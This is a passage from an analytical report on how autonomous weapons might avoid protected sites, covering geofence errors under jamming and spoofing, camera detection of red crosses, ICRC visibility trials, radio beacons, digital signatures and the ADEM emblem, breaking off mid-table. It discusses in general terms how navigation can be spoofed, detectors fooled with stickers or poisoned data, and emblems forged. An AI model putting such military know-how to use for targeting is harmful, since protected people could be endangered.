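In a dense city with two such sites per square kilometre, scattered at random, the closed areas would cover about 30 percent of the city with normal navigation and 50 percent under jamming, allowing for overlaps. Since schools, clinics and places of worship all count, a real city could easily have more sites. Under jamming, an army would lose the use of this weapon in half the city, and an enemy that worked out where the closed areas were could put its guns there.

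The closed areas do restrict the army, but partly because of the weapon it chose. It could still consider other means of attack there, subject to the ordinary law. It could also use a slower weapon or a smaller warhead. At 40 metres a second, with good navigation, the stopping distance rises to 200 metres and the closed area to 0.46 square kilometres, a larger increase than jamming causes in the table. A fixed-wing weapon cannot stop and has to turn, which takes even more room at high speed.

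Commanders may be tempted to shrink the buffer instead, and the navigation error is the easiest part to adjust without anyone noticing. If an error of "10 metres" means that 95 percent of readings fall within 10 metres of the true position, one reading in twenty is further off. Using a figure that only half the readings meet would narrow the buffer and open more of the city to attack without changing the formula. An agreement that relies on buffers should therefore specify how often the true position may lie outside the stated error.

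### When the calculated position is wrong

A fixed-width buffer fails under jamming. If a weapon keeps the 120-metre buffer when its error has grown to 100 metres, a target it locates 125 metres from the hospital may be only 25 metres away. The warhead's effects would then reach 25 metres into the grounds, before allowing for stopping distance.

A receiver can usually detect that it has lost the satellite signal. Until the signal returns, a weapon can estimate its movement with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, but small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute, about 100 metres after two minutes and twenty seconds, and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. The buffer has to grow as fast as the error, and at some point the weapon must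 give up the attack.

An army has good reason to dislike that rule, since it lets the enemy stop an attack with a jammer. The army would rather have a weapon that keeps attacking when jammed. But jamming degrades such a weapon's navigation, which can put a hospital at greater risk even when the defenders are jamming to protect the town.

Spoofing is more dangerous than jamming because the receiver may detect no problem. A false signal could shift the calculated position by two kilometres while the receiver still reported an error of 10 metres. The weapon would then avoid a patch of ground two kilometres from the hospital and treat the hospital itself as open to attack. A wider buffer would help only if it were wider than the shift. A second navigation source can reveal a sudden jump, though a spoofer who shifts the position slowly may keep the difference too small to notice. NASA's team gave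 Safeguard a backup that used radio transmitters on the ground, but an army would struggle to install these in a city held by its enemy.

Jamming in Ukraine has led developers to build drones that navigate without satellites. Some compare camera images with stored images of the ground, while others track their movement from one camera frame to the next or combine cameras with inertial sensors. Drones that match images can correct their accumulated error and are much harder to spoof by radio. But matching can fail in snow, smoke or darkness, or where bombardment has changed the streets since the stored images were taken. The buffer around a protected zone should therefore depend on how good the latest match was.

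Other drones use software only for the last part of the attack. They lock on to a shape in the camera image and steer towards it after the radio link has failed. A drone can do this without data on its own position, in which case it cannot apply a geofence.

Mapping can add errors that the weapon's receiver cannot detect. Coordinates refer to a particular model of the earth, called a datum, and reading them with the wrong datum can shift a hospital's plotted position by 100 metres or more. Confusing number formats can shift it much further. If a clerk enters 34 degrees 30 minutes (34.5 degrees) as 34.30 degrees, the error is about 22 kilometres. The buffer should allow for ordinary map errors, but only a check against an image of the site will catch a mistake as large as the clerk's.

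### Moving convoys and late updates

The mathematics of moving boundaries is well understood. Titolo and colleagues mention that PolyCARP can represent storms as moving polygons, and a convoy could be encoded in the same way. But even with a tracker on the lead vehicle, position reports go out of date quickly, so the buffer must also include the convoy's speed multiplied by the age of the last report. At 40 kilometres an hour, a 30-second-old report adds about 330 metres, more than the entire buffer around the hospital under jamming.

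Safeguard's polygons stay fixed once the flight begins, which suits a drone inspecting power lines for half an hour. If a weapon circles for several hours, its no-strike list may go out of date before it attacks. Without a radio link, officers who learned of a new clinic after launch could not stop an attack on it. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) sets out the legal requirement that they do so.

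An update with four corners, two dates and a reference number fits into about a hundred bytes, so a weak or intermittent link might be enough. The weapon must check that the message is genuine, or the enemy could block strikes across the whole city by sending fake messages about clinics that don't exist. As with automatic changes to the list itself, messages sent during flight should be able to add protected sites but not remove them. If no link is available, the army can only shorten the flight or restrict it to an area where new protected sites are unlikely to appear.

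### Limits that are missing or easy to remove

Many of the drones that armies now use in large numbers have no geofence for protected sites. Soldiers and volunteers assemble them from hobby parts, and some have no satellite receiver, because it adds cost and is of little use under jamming. Popular hobby autopilots already include a basic geofence, but someone has to load the boundaries and keep it switched on.

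A hospital might try to enforce a boundary from the ground instead. The low-cost geofence with the one-second delay used a radio jammer to disconnect a small drone from its controller. Its developers stress that it does not depend on the drone's own software, but it needs a tracking unit that they had attached to the drone, which no attacker would carry. Jamming would also have no effect on an autonomous weapon that no longer needs a radio link.

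Even a widely installed geofence lasts only as long as the people who control the software want it to. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced a geofence around airports in 2013. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that the company later added more zones voluntarily, since American rules required only a warning to operators. In January 2025, DJI replaced its own data for the United States with official data from the aviation regulator and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). It had begun making similar changes in Europe a year earlier. The app still warns pilots, but they now decide whether to stay out. Newsshooter quotes the company as saying that the system had always been "educational", not a means of enforcement, although it had blocked flights.

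DJI's change was public and arguably reasonable, because pilots with official permission no longer needed DJI's approval as well. But it shows that a limit is a weak promise when one party can remove it with a software update. An army has even more control over its own weapons than DJI has over its customers' drones, and outsiders may never learn that it has changed the software.

Designers can make these limits harder to remove. In Arkin's governor, changing the stored rules drawn from the law of war required permission from two people, though each rule also had a switch that could record an operator's override. A weapon could at least keep a tamper-resistant record of every change. Requiring two people's permission would stop one angry operator from changing the rules alone, and the record would help investigators afterwards. But a command set on the attack could still order both people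 to approve the change.

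## Recognising emblems and protected people with sensors

A geofence protects only the places programmed into it. An autonomous weapon has to rely on its sensors to spare an ambulance on the road, a clinic that opened yesterday or a wounded soldier in a ditch.

### How software finds a red cross

To build a detector, engineers collect many pictures, draw a box around each red cross and label it. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, then produces its own boxes and labels for each picture. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's boxes match the engineers'. The network can then find crosses in new pictures, if they are similar enough to the training pictures.

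Faster R-CNN, a common detector, first proposes regions of the picture that may contain an object, then gives each region a label and a score. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, ran it on video of a mobile military hospital, where it marked the tents, the trucks and the red crosses on them. When the box around a cross lay inside the box around a tent, the system could use a simple rule to infer that the cross was on the tent. A weapon would need to link each cross to an object in this way because its target profile describes trucks and tents, not crosses.

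Engineers also have to choose the minimum score at which the detector reports an emblem. The detector will miss faded crosses if they set it high, and will report red awnings and shop signs as crosses if they set it low.

A detector can only return labels it learned in training. According to Just Security, militaries train targeting AI mainly to detect signs of a threat, and most of their battlefield footage shows combat and lawful targets. A network trained on that footage may have no label for an ambulance and would then probably label one "truck".

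### Distance and angle

The best measurements of how far away an emblem is visible are more than 30 years old and concern human eyes. Between June 1989 and April 1990, the ICRC tested flags, stickers and painted boards with the help of the Swiss armed forces and a British lifeboat service. Cauderay (1990), in *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports*, reports the results:

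| Emblem | Seen from | Result in daylight with the naked eye |
|---|---|---|
| 10-metre red cross flag | Air | Not visible at 5,000 m |
| 5-metre red cross flag | Air | Not recognisable at 3,000 m |
| 3-metre red crescent flag | Air | Barely discernible at 2,000 m |
| 1-metre cross on an ambulance | Air | Not visible at 1,000 m, the shortest distance tried |
| 2-metre crosses on a lifeboat | Air and sea | Recognisable to about 700 m, but not beyond 900 m |
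| Armbands, tabards and helmets | Ground | Recognisable with certainty only at 100 m |

The flag tests took place in weather that occurs on only about one day in five. The ICRC already knew that the emblem's visibility was limited. Eberlin (1982) had warned in *The identification of medical aircraft in periods of armed conflict* that its visual range was often much less than 1,000 metres, shorter than the range of homing missiles.

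Judging by the trials, people can recognise an emblem from roughly a few hundred times its width. For a one-metre cross on an ambulance, that might be 400 metres. A weapon flying at 40 metres a second covers that distance in ten seconds. If it needs 200 metres to stop, as in the earlier geofence example, it has five seconds to find the cross and start breaking off.

A camera is similarly limited by its pixels. If a drone's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 40-degree field of view, its picture at 1,000 metres covers a strip about 730 metres wide, or 38 centimetres per pixel. A one-metre emblem is then fewer than three pixels across, and the arms of the cross, at 20 centimetres, are half a pixel wide. No software can reliably distinguish that from a red tarpaulin. At 100 metres the emblem is 26 pixels across and easy to read. A tenfold zoom lens gives the same detail from 1,000 metres,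 but the picture then covers only 73 metres of ground, so the drone needs another way to determine where to point the camera.

Recognition also depends on the viewing angle. The Swiss aircraft looked down at about 20 degrees below the horizontal, an angle at which a flag lying flat appears about a third as tall as it is wide (the sine of 20 degrees is 0.34). The results were somewhat better from directly overhead. A weapon approaching low may never get a clear view of a cross on a flat roof, so the building would need one on the wall as well.

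### Darkness and heat

Painted emblems disappear in images from the thermal cameras that many drones use at night, because these cameras show heat, not colour. In the ICRC's night trials, the emblem was not recognisable through a thermal camera on any of eight one-metre boards made with different paints and materials. From 50 metres, the board was visible but the cross was not. Engine heat obscured the crosses on the ambulances.

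Image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, did better. Through them, observers could recognise most of the boards at up to 200 metres on a dark, rainy night. But some materials that were expected to help made the emblem harder to recognise. A fluorescent red cross looked like a plain shiny white square, and crosses on a reflective white background were hard or impossible to make out. An emblem made from a material that looks bright in headlights may therefore be invisible through a soldier's night sight.

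The ICRC then tried adhesive tape that reflects heat. The tape works best when it faces the sky, presumably because it reflects the cold sky and looks colder than the cloth around it. *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) describes trials from 1993 to 1995. In rain and under thick cloud, taped crosses on a lifeboat were barely identifiable through a thermal camera in a helicopter. In dry weather, crosses on flags of two to ten metres on a roof were visible by day and night, until dew formed on the tape and dimmed them. Loye concluded that tape had become essential wherever armies used thermal cameras.

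Thermal tape is probably the cheapest improvement. Without it, a weapon with only a thermal camera cannot recognise a painted emblem, however good its software. The strike on World Central Kitchen suggests that an aid convoy that must travel at night needs the tape more than larger logos. The tape helps software only if the training images include taped emblems, which appear in thermal images as light and dark shapes with no red.

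### Damage and deliberate alteration

An emblem may be partly covered by dust or torn by a blast. People can still recognise it because they know what a flag on a hospital is likely to be. Software can learn to do this from pictures of damaged emblems, but only if engineers include them in the training data. The ICRC warned in 2019 that image-recognition systems do not understand meaning or context, and make mistakes that a person never would.

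An enemy can exploit such mistakes. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes how small stickers on a stop sign make self-driving cars misidentify it. Similar stickers could make a detector overlook a red cross, though few people have both a motive and the chance to put them on a hospital. Tampering with the training data is more worrying, because it could affect every weapon that uses the network. Devitt and colleagues would therefore protect training data from alteration and forbid developers to start from weights of unknown origin.

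### What developers have published

The Australian company Athena AI sells software that labels objects on a soldier's screen. In its product sheet (Athena AI, 2023), the company promises better compliance with the law of armed conflict and cites reviews by Australia's defence science agency and Deakin University, but it gives no error rates and does not mention the red cross. Devitt and colleagues show pictures of their detector's successes, but readers cannot work out from these how often it fails. Public research from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to supply the missing error rates.

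The Boshuijzen-van Burken study, written for the Australian Army, tested whether such labels change what people do. In 2024, military cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels imitating Athena's, not all of them correct, and others had no labels. The labels made no significant difference in the first round, with 54 cadets, or in the second, with 27 other cadets and blurred footage. An unusual object had a large effect. Cadets decided correctly an estimated 94 percent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 percent when the person held an oddly shaped camera.

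None of the labels concerned emblems, and real operators may be tired and under fire, so the result may not apply to emblems in combat. It still casts doubt on whether adding "red cross" to an operator's screen will stop a strike the operator has already decided on. Several cadets also stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. An autonomous weapon would not have this problem, since its software could make the label block the strike directly, but nobody would then be there to notice a wrong label.

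Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches chosen databases for hospitals, schools and homes near a target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* It can therefore find a hospital in total darkness, but it repeats any error in the databases.

Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that snow, foliage and decoys hinder Maven, the American military's image recognition system, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert. This is only loosely comparable to recognising emblems, because Maven looks for targets that are often camouflaged, whereas an emblem is meant to be conspicuous, and image recognition has improved greatly since Maven's early versions. Today's large models can probably recognise a clean red cross in a sharp photograph without special training, but a cheap drone may have to do so on a small chip,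 from a few blurred frames.

### What a 5 percent miss rate means

Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of emblems. In 1,000 encounters with marked ambulances and clinics, it will miss 50. If the weapon scans three times in each encounter, and each scan fails independently, all three fail in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the encounters, or about 0.1 in 1,000.

But if mud covers the cross, it covers it in all three looks. The benefit of looking again depends on how many of the misses have a cause that lasts:

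| Share of misses with a lasting cause | Expected misses in 1,000 encounters after three looks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One fifth | 10 |
| Half | 25 |
| Four fifths | 40 |
| All | 50 |

Three frames taken by the same camera within a second have nearly everything in common, including the mud, the light, the angle and the network's weights, so their result will be near the bottom of the table. Adding a thermal camera would help in darkness, but only if the emblem has thermal tape. A stored list of hospitals would help more, because neither mud nor darkness affects it.

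Looking more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a red cross on 2 percent of military vehicles at each look, and the looks are independent. If a single report is enough to stop a strike, the weapon will wrongly spare 59 of 1,000 military vehicles after three looks. If at least two of the three looks must report a cross, it will wrongly spare only about one, but it will miss about seven in 1,000 marked ambulances rather than 0.1. An army could make this change in one line of code to reduce false alarms, so any promise about emblems should state how many looks must report one to stop a strike.

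If a weapon searching for tanks misses the emblem on an ambulance, it will attack only if it also mistakes the ambulance for a tank. If that happened 1 percent of the time, independently of the first error, 50 missed emblems would lead to an average of 0.5 strikes. But the two errors are probably not independent, because dust that hides the emblem also blurs the vehicle's outline.

### Aid workers and vehicles without an emblem

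Most people the law protects carry no mark. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Distinctive or protective emblems, signs and signals* notes that the law provides no special sign for civilians or civilian buildings. Commanders have to identify the military target instead.

Aid organisations use a great many logos of their own. Engineers could train a detector on the UN's blue markings and the logos of large charities, but it would still miss a local group that began delivering bread last week with a hand-painted sign. Armies also leave some medical posts unmarked to avoid revealing camouflaged units nearby, and Chatham House notes that medical organisations in some recent conflicts have stopped marking their facilities too. A missing emblem must therefore never count as evidence that a target is military.

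On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The operators had followed a white Toyota for hours and mistaken the containers in it for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the military later accepted that the containers held water. An article in Just Security warns that an AI system built on a similar assumption about containers could cause more such tragedies.

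A perfect emblem detector would not have prevented the Kabul strike, because the car had no emblem. The operators mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack, and software trained on such operators' earlier judgements would probably make the same mistake. A weapon that attacked only objects recognisable as military by their shape, such as tanks, would not have attacked the Toyota. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature would therefore protect people like Ahmadi better than any improvement in detecting emblems.

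### Wounded and surrendering people

Soldiers who surrender, or whose wounds have put them out of the fight, become protected where they stand or lie. They rarely have anything to display except a white cloth. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose that a weapon's cameras should recognise their condition directly. A fuller version, *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), sets out how to build the system:

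1. Write rules that separate protected situations from similar ones, such as a soldier lying in ambush.
2. Collect daylight and thermal footage from drones, the internet, films and video games, balanced between fighters and protected people and between day and night.
3. Train a network in pose estimation, which classifies what people are doing from the position of their bodies, with labels such as "fighting", "lurking" and "injured".
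4. Train it further against a second network that produces misleading images, so that it is harder to fool.
5. Shrink the result until it fits on a drone's processor.

If the network recognises a protected person, an autonomous weapon aborts the attack, while a piloted one alerts its operator.

Hinck and colleagues give no test results, and recognising a wounded person is much harder than finding a red cross. An emblem has a fixed shape, but a wounded man lying on his stomach can have the same shape as a sniper in that position. The 2024 paper suggests body temperature as a further clue, but this is of doubtful use because a thermal camera mostly measures the surface temperature of clothing.

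Suppose a drone's camera observes 1,000 soldiers, 50 of them too badly wounded to fight. If the network recognises 90 percent of the wounded and wrongly classes 5 percent of the others as wounded, it will spare 45 wounded soldiers and about 48 who can still fight. Five wounded soldiers will remain open to attack. Once soldiers learned that lying still turned the weapon away, many more would do it, and commanders would press for a stricter setting that left more of the wounded unprotected. (The figures are invented, and a real network could do better or worse.)

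The papers also suggest that the weapon could instead recognise combatants and spare everyone else. This is a better default for civilians, because the weapon holds its fire when it fails to recognise someone. It doesn't help a wounded soldier, who is still wearing a uniform and may have a rifle beside him.

Surrender may be easier to recognise because people deliberately make it visible. In Australian trials by Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, a detector picked out a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two with raised hands at a distance from a rifle. Devitt and colleagues suggest tracking whether a person holding a gun drops it and then raises both hands. This takes several seconds of footage, but a loitering munition in its final dive may have only two or three. Their published examples are also highly magnified.

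Camera-based recognition is worth adding to a weapon that people already supervise, because it can prompt an operator to look again, but it does not justify releasing an autonomous weapon against people. Even a good network would have to infer from a few seconds of video whether a person was still able and willing to fight, and soldiers on the ground often cannot tell.

### Whether visible marking protects

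GISF reports that aid organisations can no longer rely on their long-held assumption that a visible logo makes them safer. In data from Insecurity Insight, being clearly identifiable has not consistently reduced or increased the risk.

Marking may still affect risk despite this finding, because opposite effects in different places can cancel out. If a logo halved the risk from an army in one district and raised the risk from a militia in the next by half, the average would not change if the two districts were equally dangerous to begin with. A simple comparison of marked and unmarked vehicles can also mislead because organisations choose where to display their logos, probably more often where they expect fighters to respect them. Insecurity Insight's own advice, which GISF reproduces, is to reassess rooftop logos in each setting, because they may protect in some and attract attention in others.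 Some organisations have to mark their vehicles because the authorities do not let unmarked ones move.

GISF argues that attackers can now see the marks, and that the question is whether they respect them. A roof logo is typically more than a metre across and is easy to read through a modern drone's camera. Recent attacks support the argument. ASIS International's *Short Range High Impact Drones* quotes Christian Poonwah, a security consultant in Kyiv, on a clearly marked UN convoy that drones attacked in May 2026, first on the road and again at its destination. The papers by Hinck and colleagues reproduce drone footage, taken just before the drones dropped explosives on soldiers, that was clear enough for the pilots to see that the soldiers appeared to be wounded and to hold back.

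For a piloted drone in daylight, GISF is largely right. The old ICRC trials do not contradict it, because small drones fly much closer than the Swiss aircraft did and can zoom in. But painted logos still do not show up on thermal cameras, and the ICRC warns that an attacker using a drone with low-quality images may be unable to judge the likely harm to civilians. For an autonomous weapon, visibility is still in question, because software cannot recognise a logo it was not trained on, even if any pilot could read it.

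Like a geofence, a machine built to respect emblems would prevent strikes that a pilot makes out of anger or indifference, but not strikes that commanders want. Hinck and colleagues observe that an army could switch off the recognition feature and blame a software fault. It could also use the feature to find targets, just as it could use a list of coordinates.

An army that wants its weapons to avoid attacking anything marked with a protective emblem should publish the minimum size of cross its detectors need, whether the cross should be on the roof or the walls, and which thermal tape to use. It could do this without revealing its software, and a hospital could then put up a mark that the detectors have a reasonable chance of recognising. However, the enemy could follow the same instructions to disguise an ammunition truck, and a camera image of a correctly made red cross does not show whether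 the people who painted it were entitled to use it.

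## Marking protected sites with signals that machines can read and check

A machine-readable emblem is a protective mark sent as a signal or data, which a weapon can detect without interpreting a picture. If the signal also carries proof of who issued it, the weapon can validate the emblem, which means checking that it is authentic and belongs to the thing that bears it.

### The signals in Annex I

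By the 1970s the ICRC had concluded that protection could no longer rest "solely on a visual distinctive emblem", according to D'Cunha and Vignati, in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*. Annex I to Additional Protocol I therefore describes three kinds of signal that can supplement the red cross:

| Signal | How it works | Problem for an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing blue light | Identifies a medical aircraft, including at night | Police cars use blue lights too, and anyone can buy one |
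| Radio message | The crew announce who they are, where they are and where they are going | The message is meant for people who are listening |
| Radar transponder | A device on the aircraft answers a radar's query with an agreed code | The weapon needs a radar that can send the query, and anyone can set the code |

D'Cunha and Vignati report that certain medical ships and aircraft use light and radio signals. These signals work for them because other crews at sea and in the air carry radios and keep watch. A small loitering munition usually has no radar that can query a transponder and no software that can interpret a spoken message. Even if a weapon received one of these signals, it could not validate it, because none of them proves that the sender is entitled to use it.

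### A beacon at the hospital

Hinck and colleagues, who work at two universities and colleges of the German armed forces in Hamburg, designed a signal for autonomous weapons in 2023 and revised it in *A next-generation protective emblem*. In the revised version, a hospital would stop an attack in five steps:

1. A beacon at the hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal that contains the hospital's position and a secure code.
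2. The weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out its own position relative to the hospital.
3. The weapon queries a database to check that a protected site is registered at that position and that the code is authentic.
4. If so, the weapon sends a radio query to an RFID tag at the hospital. (An RFID tag is a small chip with an antenna that replies to a reader with stored data, like the security tags in shops.)
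5. The tag answers, and the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

Hinck and colleagues have not reported building or testing the system, but simple arithmetic shows which steps are realistic. They put the range of radar signals at roughly 1 to 100 kilometres, and that of battery-powered tags at anything from a few metres to several kilometres. Over flat ground, the curve of the earth limits a beacon on a ten-metre roof to about 40 kilometres if the weapon is flying at 50 metres. Buildings can cut that to a small fraction. The table gives the time from the first possible contact until impact, with assumed ranges:

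| Signal and range | Loitering munition at 40 m/s | Cruise missile at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon over open ground, 40 km | 17 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Beacon among buildings, 2 km | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Battery-powered tag, 300 m | 7.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

Most weapons have enough time to break off an attack after detecting the beacon, but they may not if they must also check the tag. A munition that needs 200 metres to stop has only 2.5 seconds to get an answer from a tag 300 metres away. The missile cannot turn away in that distance, because even a very hard turn, at five times the force of gravity, has a radius of nearly 1.3 kilometres. If weapons had to wait for the tag before breaking off, fast missiles would hit hospitals whose beacons they had correctly identified minutes earlier. A valid beacon should therefore be enough on its own to make a weapon break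 off.

The tag is still useful when someone is spoofing satellite navigation. A weapon whose navigation was off by two kilometres could receive the beacon, find the hospital in the database and wrongly calculate that its target was somewhere else. A reply from a short-range tag would show that the hospital was nearby, whatever position the weapon had calculated.

The database query is a weaker part of the design. It requires a radio link when jamming is most likely. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring the case to a person if the link fails, but that also requires a link. Engineers could store the database on board instead, but the weapon would then be carrying a no-strike list, and the beacon would work only for hospitals already on it. A clinic that opened yesterday would have a beacon but no entry, so it would be protected only if the signal itself included proof that it was genuine.

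### Power, jamming and old weapons

Unlike a painted cross, a beacon needs electricity, and hospitals in besieged towns often have to choose what to run on their generators. The 2024 paper describes an alternative that needs no power, in which medics lay out the tents and containers of a field hospital in a large cross. Some missiles navigate by measuring the shape of the ground beneath them with radar and comparing it with a stored map. Such a missile could detect the cross and break off its attack. This would work only for missiles that navigate this way, and only for hospitals whose layout someone is free to choose.

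Jamming a beacon is easy because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a weapon is ten kilometres from the beacon and one kilometre from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Whoever operates the jammer may not want the hospital destroyed, since both sides also jam to protect themselves. A beacon can also stop transmitting because its generator has run out of fuel, so a missing signal should carry no more weight than a missing red cross.

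Weapons would need a suitable radar receiver, satellite navigation, a database link and a tag reader. Hinck and colleagues would require all of this in new weapons and would refit or retire old ones, though they doubt that every manufacturer and government would comply. Their doubt is justified, because an army might add a receiver to a missile that costs a million dollars but is unlikely to add one to cheap drones made from hobby parts.

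A beacon also reveals its location to everyone within range. This matters little for a city hospital, but a dressing station's beacon could give away the camouflaged troops beside it. Hinck and colleagues therefore advise against long-range transmitters on mobile units and would give armoured ambulances short-range tags, but fast weapons receive short-range signals too late to respond. Armies also have missiles that home in on radar transmitters, and a hospital's beacon could attract them unless their makers had programmed them to recognise it.

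### How a signature replaces a shared secret

Military aircraft already identify each other by radio using a system called Identification Friend or Foe, in which one aircraft sends a coded query and a friendly one sends back the right answer. This works because allies share secret codes and keep them from the enemy. But a hospital has to convince the enemy that it is a hospital. If it used the same kind of system, the enemy would need the secret to check the hospital's signal and could then use it to forge that signal.

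A digital signature avoids this problem. The hospital's computer creates two linked numbers: a private key, which the hospital keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. The computer combines a message with the private key to produce a signature, a short string of data. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message, but not to sign another message. If somebody changes even one digit of the coordinates in the message, the check fails.

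The weapon also has to check that the public key belongs to a hospital. An authority that the weapon is programmed to accept, such as a health ministry, can sign a statement to that effect, called a certificate. Web browsers use the same method to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. A certificate in the usual format takes up one or two kilobytes, while a simple tag holds about one, so Hinck and colleagues expect that engineers will have to shrink it. This is manageable, because coordinates, dates and a modern signature fit into less than 200 bytes if the weapon already holds the authority's public key.

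A signature proves who vouched for a message, but not that the message is true. A ministry can sign a message that falsely identifies an ammunition store as a protected site.

### Copied, moved and stolen beacons

Signatures defeat some tricks with beacons but not others:

| Trick | At a fixed site | On an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the signal and replaying it from an ammunition store | Fails, because the signed position is elsewhere | Works until the signed time is too old |
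| Moving the real beacon to an ammunition truck | Fails for the same reason | Works until the emblem expires or someone withdraws it |
| Putting ammunition inside the hospital or ambulance | Works | Works |

The second column is correct only if the weapon measures where the signal is coming from. In the 2023 version of the scheme, the weapon calculated the beacon's position from the radar signal, while in the 2024 version the beacon transmits its position. A sound design would use both methods, since a transmitted position can be copied with the rest of the signal. A receiver measures only a direction at any one moment, but the weapon can locate the source by taking two directions from different points on its path.

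Ambulances move, so their emblems cannot include a signed fixed position and have to expire quickly instead. If an emblem lasts 24 hours, a thief can use it for a day at most, but an ambulance crew cut off from headquarters for two days will be left without a valid one. An emblem that lasts a week would stay valid for that crew, but a thief could also use it for up to a week. The authority could withdraw a stolen emblem, but a weapon without a radio link would not receive the notice.

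Hinck and colleagues see withdrawing emblems as a way to punish misuse, and mention revoking every emblem used by an offending faction. That would be a mistake, because the patients in the faction's hospitals have done nothing wrong and keep their legal protection. Removing the mark would only make a machine more likely to attack them.

A machine-readable emblem is more tempting to misuse than a painted one. A red cross on an ammunition truck may make a pilot hesitate, but a forged signal could turn away every weapon programmed to respect it. Even if the weapon only paused for a human decision, the defenders would gain time to shoot it down. The misuse is also harder to expose, since nobody can photograph a radio signal, and a drone with a poor link may never report that it held fire. If the emblem is digitally signed, though, inspectors who find shells in a marked building can at least tell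 which organisation vouched for it.

### Tagging weapons instead of people

Most people whom the law protects will never carry a beacon. To protect them, Hinck and colleagues propose fitting every rifle and other portable weapon in the world with an RFID tag on an internationally agreed frequency. An autonomous weapon would spare anyone without a tag.

The attraction is that a failure protects people. If a beacon breaks down, the hospital is in danger, but if a rifle's tag breaks down, the weapon spares a soldier. Civilians would not have to buy, charge or display anything. The trouble is that a tag marks an object, and the law protects or exposes people according to what they are doing:

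| Person | Tag detected? | What the weapon would do | Whether the law allows an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed civilian | No | Spare | No |
| Soldier who has removed the tag | No | Spare | Yes |
| Badly wounded soldier lying beside a rifle | Yes | Attack | No |
| Medic with a pistol for self-defence | Yes | Attack | No |
| Farmer guarding livestock with a rifle | Yes | Attack | No |

The 2024 paper suggests training software to tell the wounded from the fighters by how their tags move. It cites a study that used tags to detect unusual behaviour by elderly people at home. That system learned each person's normal routine over time, which a weapon cannot do with a stranger in a trench. An unhurt soldier lying still would also fool the software as easily as he would fool a camera.

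The incentives are a bigger problem than the technology. An army gains if the enemy's rifles are tagged and its own are not, because its soldiers are then invisible to the enemy's autonomous weapons and can find the enemy by radio. Hinck and colleagues doubt that tags would make soldiers much easier to locate, since other tracking methods exist. But if a tag can be read from several hundred metres away, any sniper with a reader could use it to find soldiers. Soldiers would quickly cut the tags off, and no treaty could prevent it. Even if armies complied, the autonomous weapons would still be designed to target people, and the ICRC wants to ban such weapons.

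### Whiteflag

A third approach is to publish the positions of protected sites in a form that machines can read, without installing anything at the sites. Whiteflag is an open messaging protocol for conflict zones. An army, aid organisation or other participant posts a short, signed message in a standard format, stating for example that a hospital stands at certain coordinates. The message is stored on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that the American notification prototype uses. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) note in *Digital Emblems* that the protocol has specific categories for civilian infrastructure.

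Whiteflag is closer to a humanitarian notification than to an emblem. It is in effect a public feed of signed messages giving site locations, so it does not suit organisations that keep their locations private. A weapon could store the latest messages before launch, but it would rely on its own navigation to apply them, as it would with any list.

The choice of a blockchain is debatable. It lets enemies use the system without agreeing on who keeps the records, but Hinck and colleagues argue that somebody still has to decide who may issue and withdraw emblems, that writing this decision into software makes it no easier, and that in practice a few people end up running such systems anyway. They would rather give the task to a central, neutral body and suggest the ICRC. The ICRC does not want the task, and D'Cunha and Vignati, who both advise it, write that states and other competent authorities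 will decide on particular uses of the digital emblem. No international body will control or authorise those uses, they write, just as none does for the painted emblem.

### ADEM, the ICRC's emblem for computers

The ICRC is developing a digital emblem to mark computers and networks. Hospitals depend on servers for patient records, laboratory results and ambulance dispatch, and a military hacker who breaks into one may not know what it does. The ICRC recounts in *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* that it began looking for a solution in 2020 and, after nearly four years of consultations, settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM.

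Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the design in detail. For a server with patient records at the hospital near the front line, it would work as follows:

1. **Keys.** The hospital creates a main pair of keys and records a fingerprint of the public one in a website certificate. Such certificates go into public logs, so the hospital cannot show different keys to different people or later deny having used one.
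2. **Endorsement.** An authority, such as the health ministry, signs a statement that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can restrict this to certain internet addresses and set a maximum lifetime for each emblem.
3. **Emblem.** The hospital signs a short statement that the server is protected. It identifies the server by its domain name (the readable name that leads to a computer on the internet) or its numerical address, and gives a start and an expiry date.
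4. **Distribution.** The hospital publishes the emblem in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, or its network sends the emblem out in small data packets.
5. **Checking.** A military unit that comes across the server collects the emblem and the endorsements. Its software checks every signature, date and restriction.

The check has more than two possible results:

| Result | What the software has established |
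|---|---|
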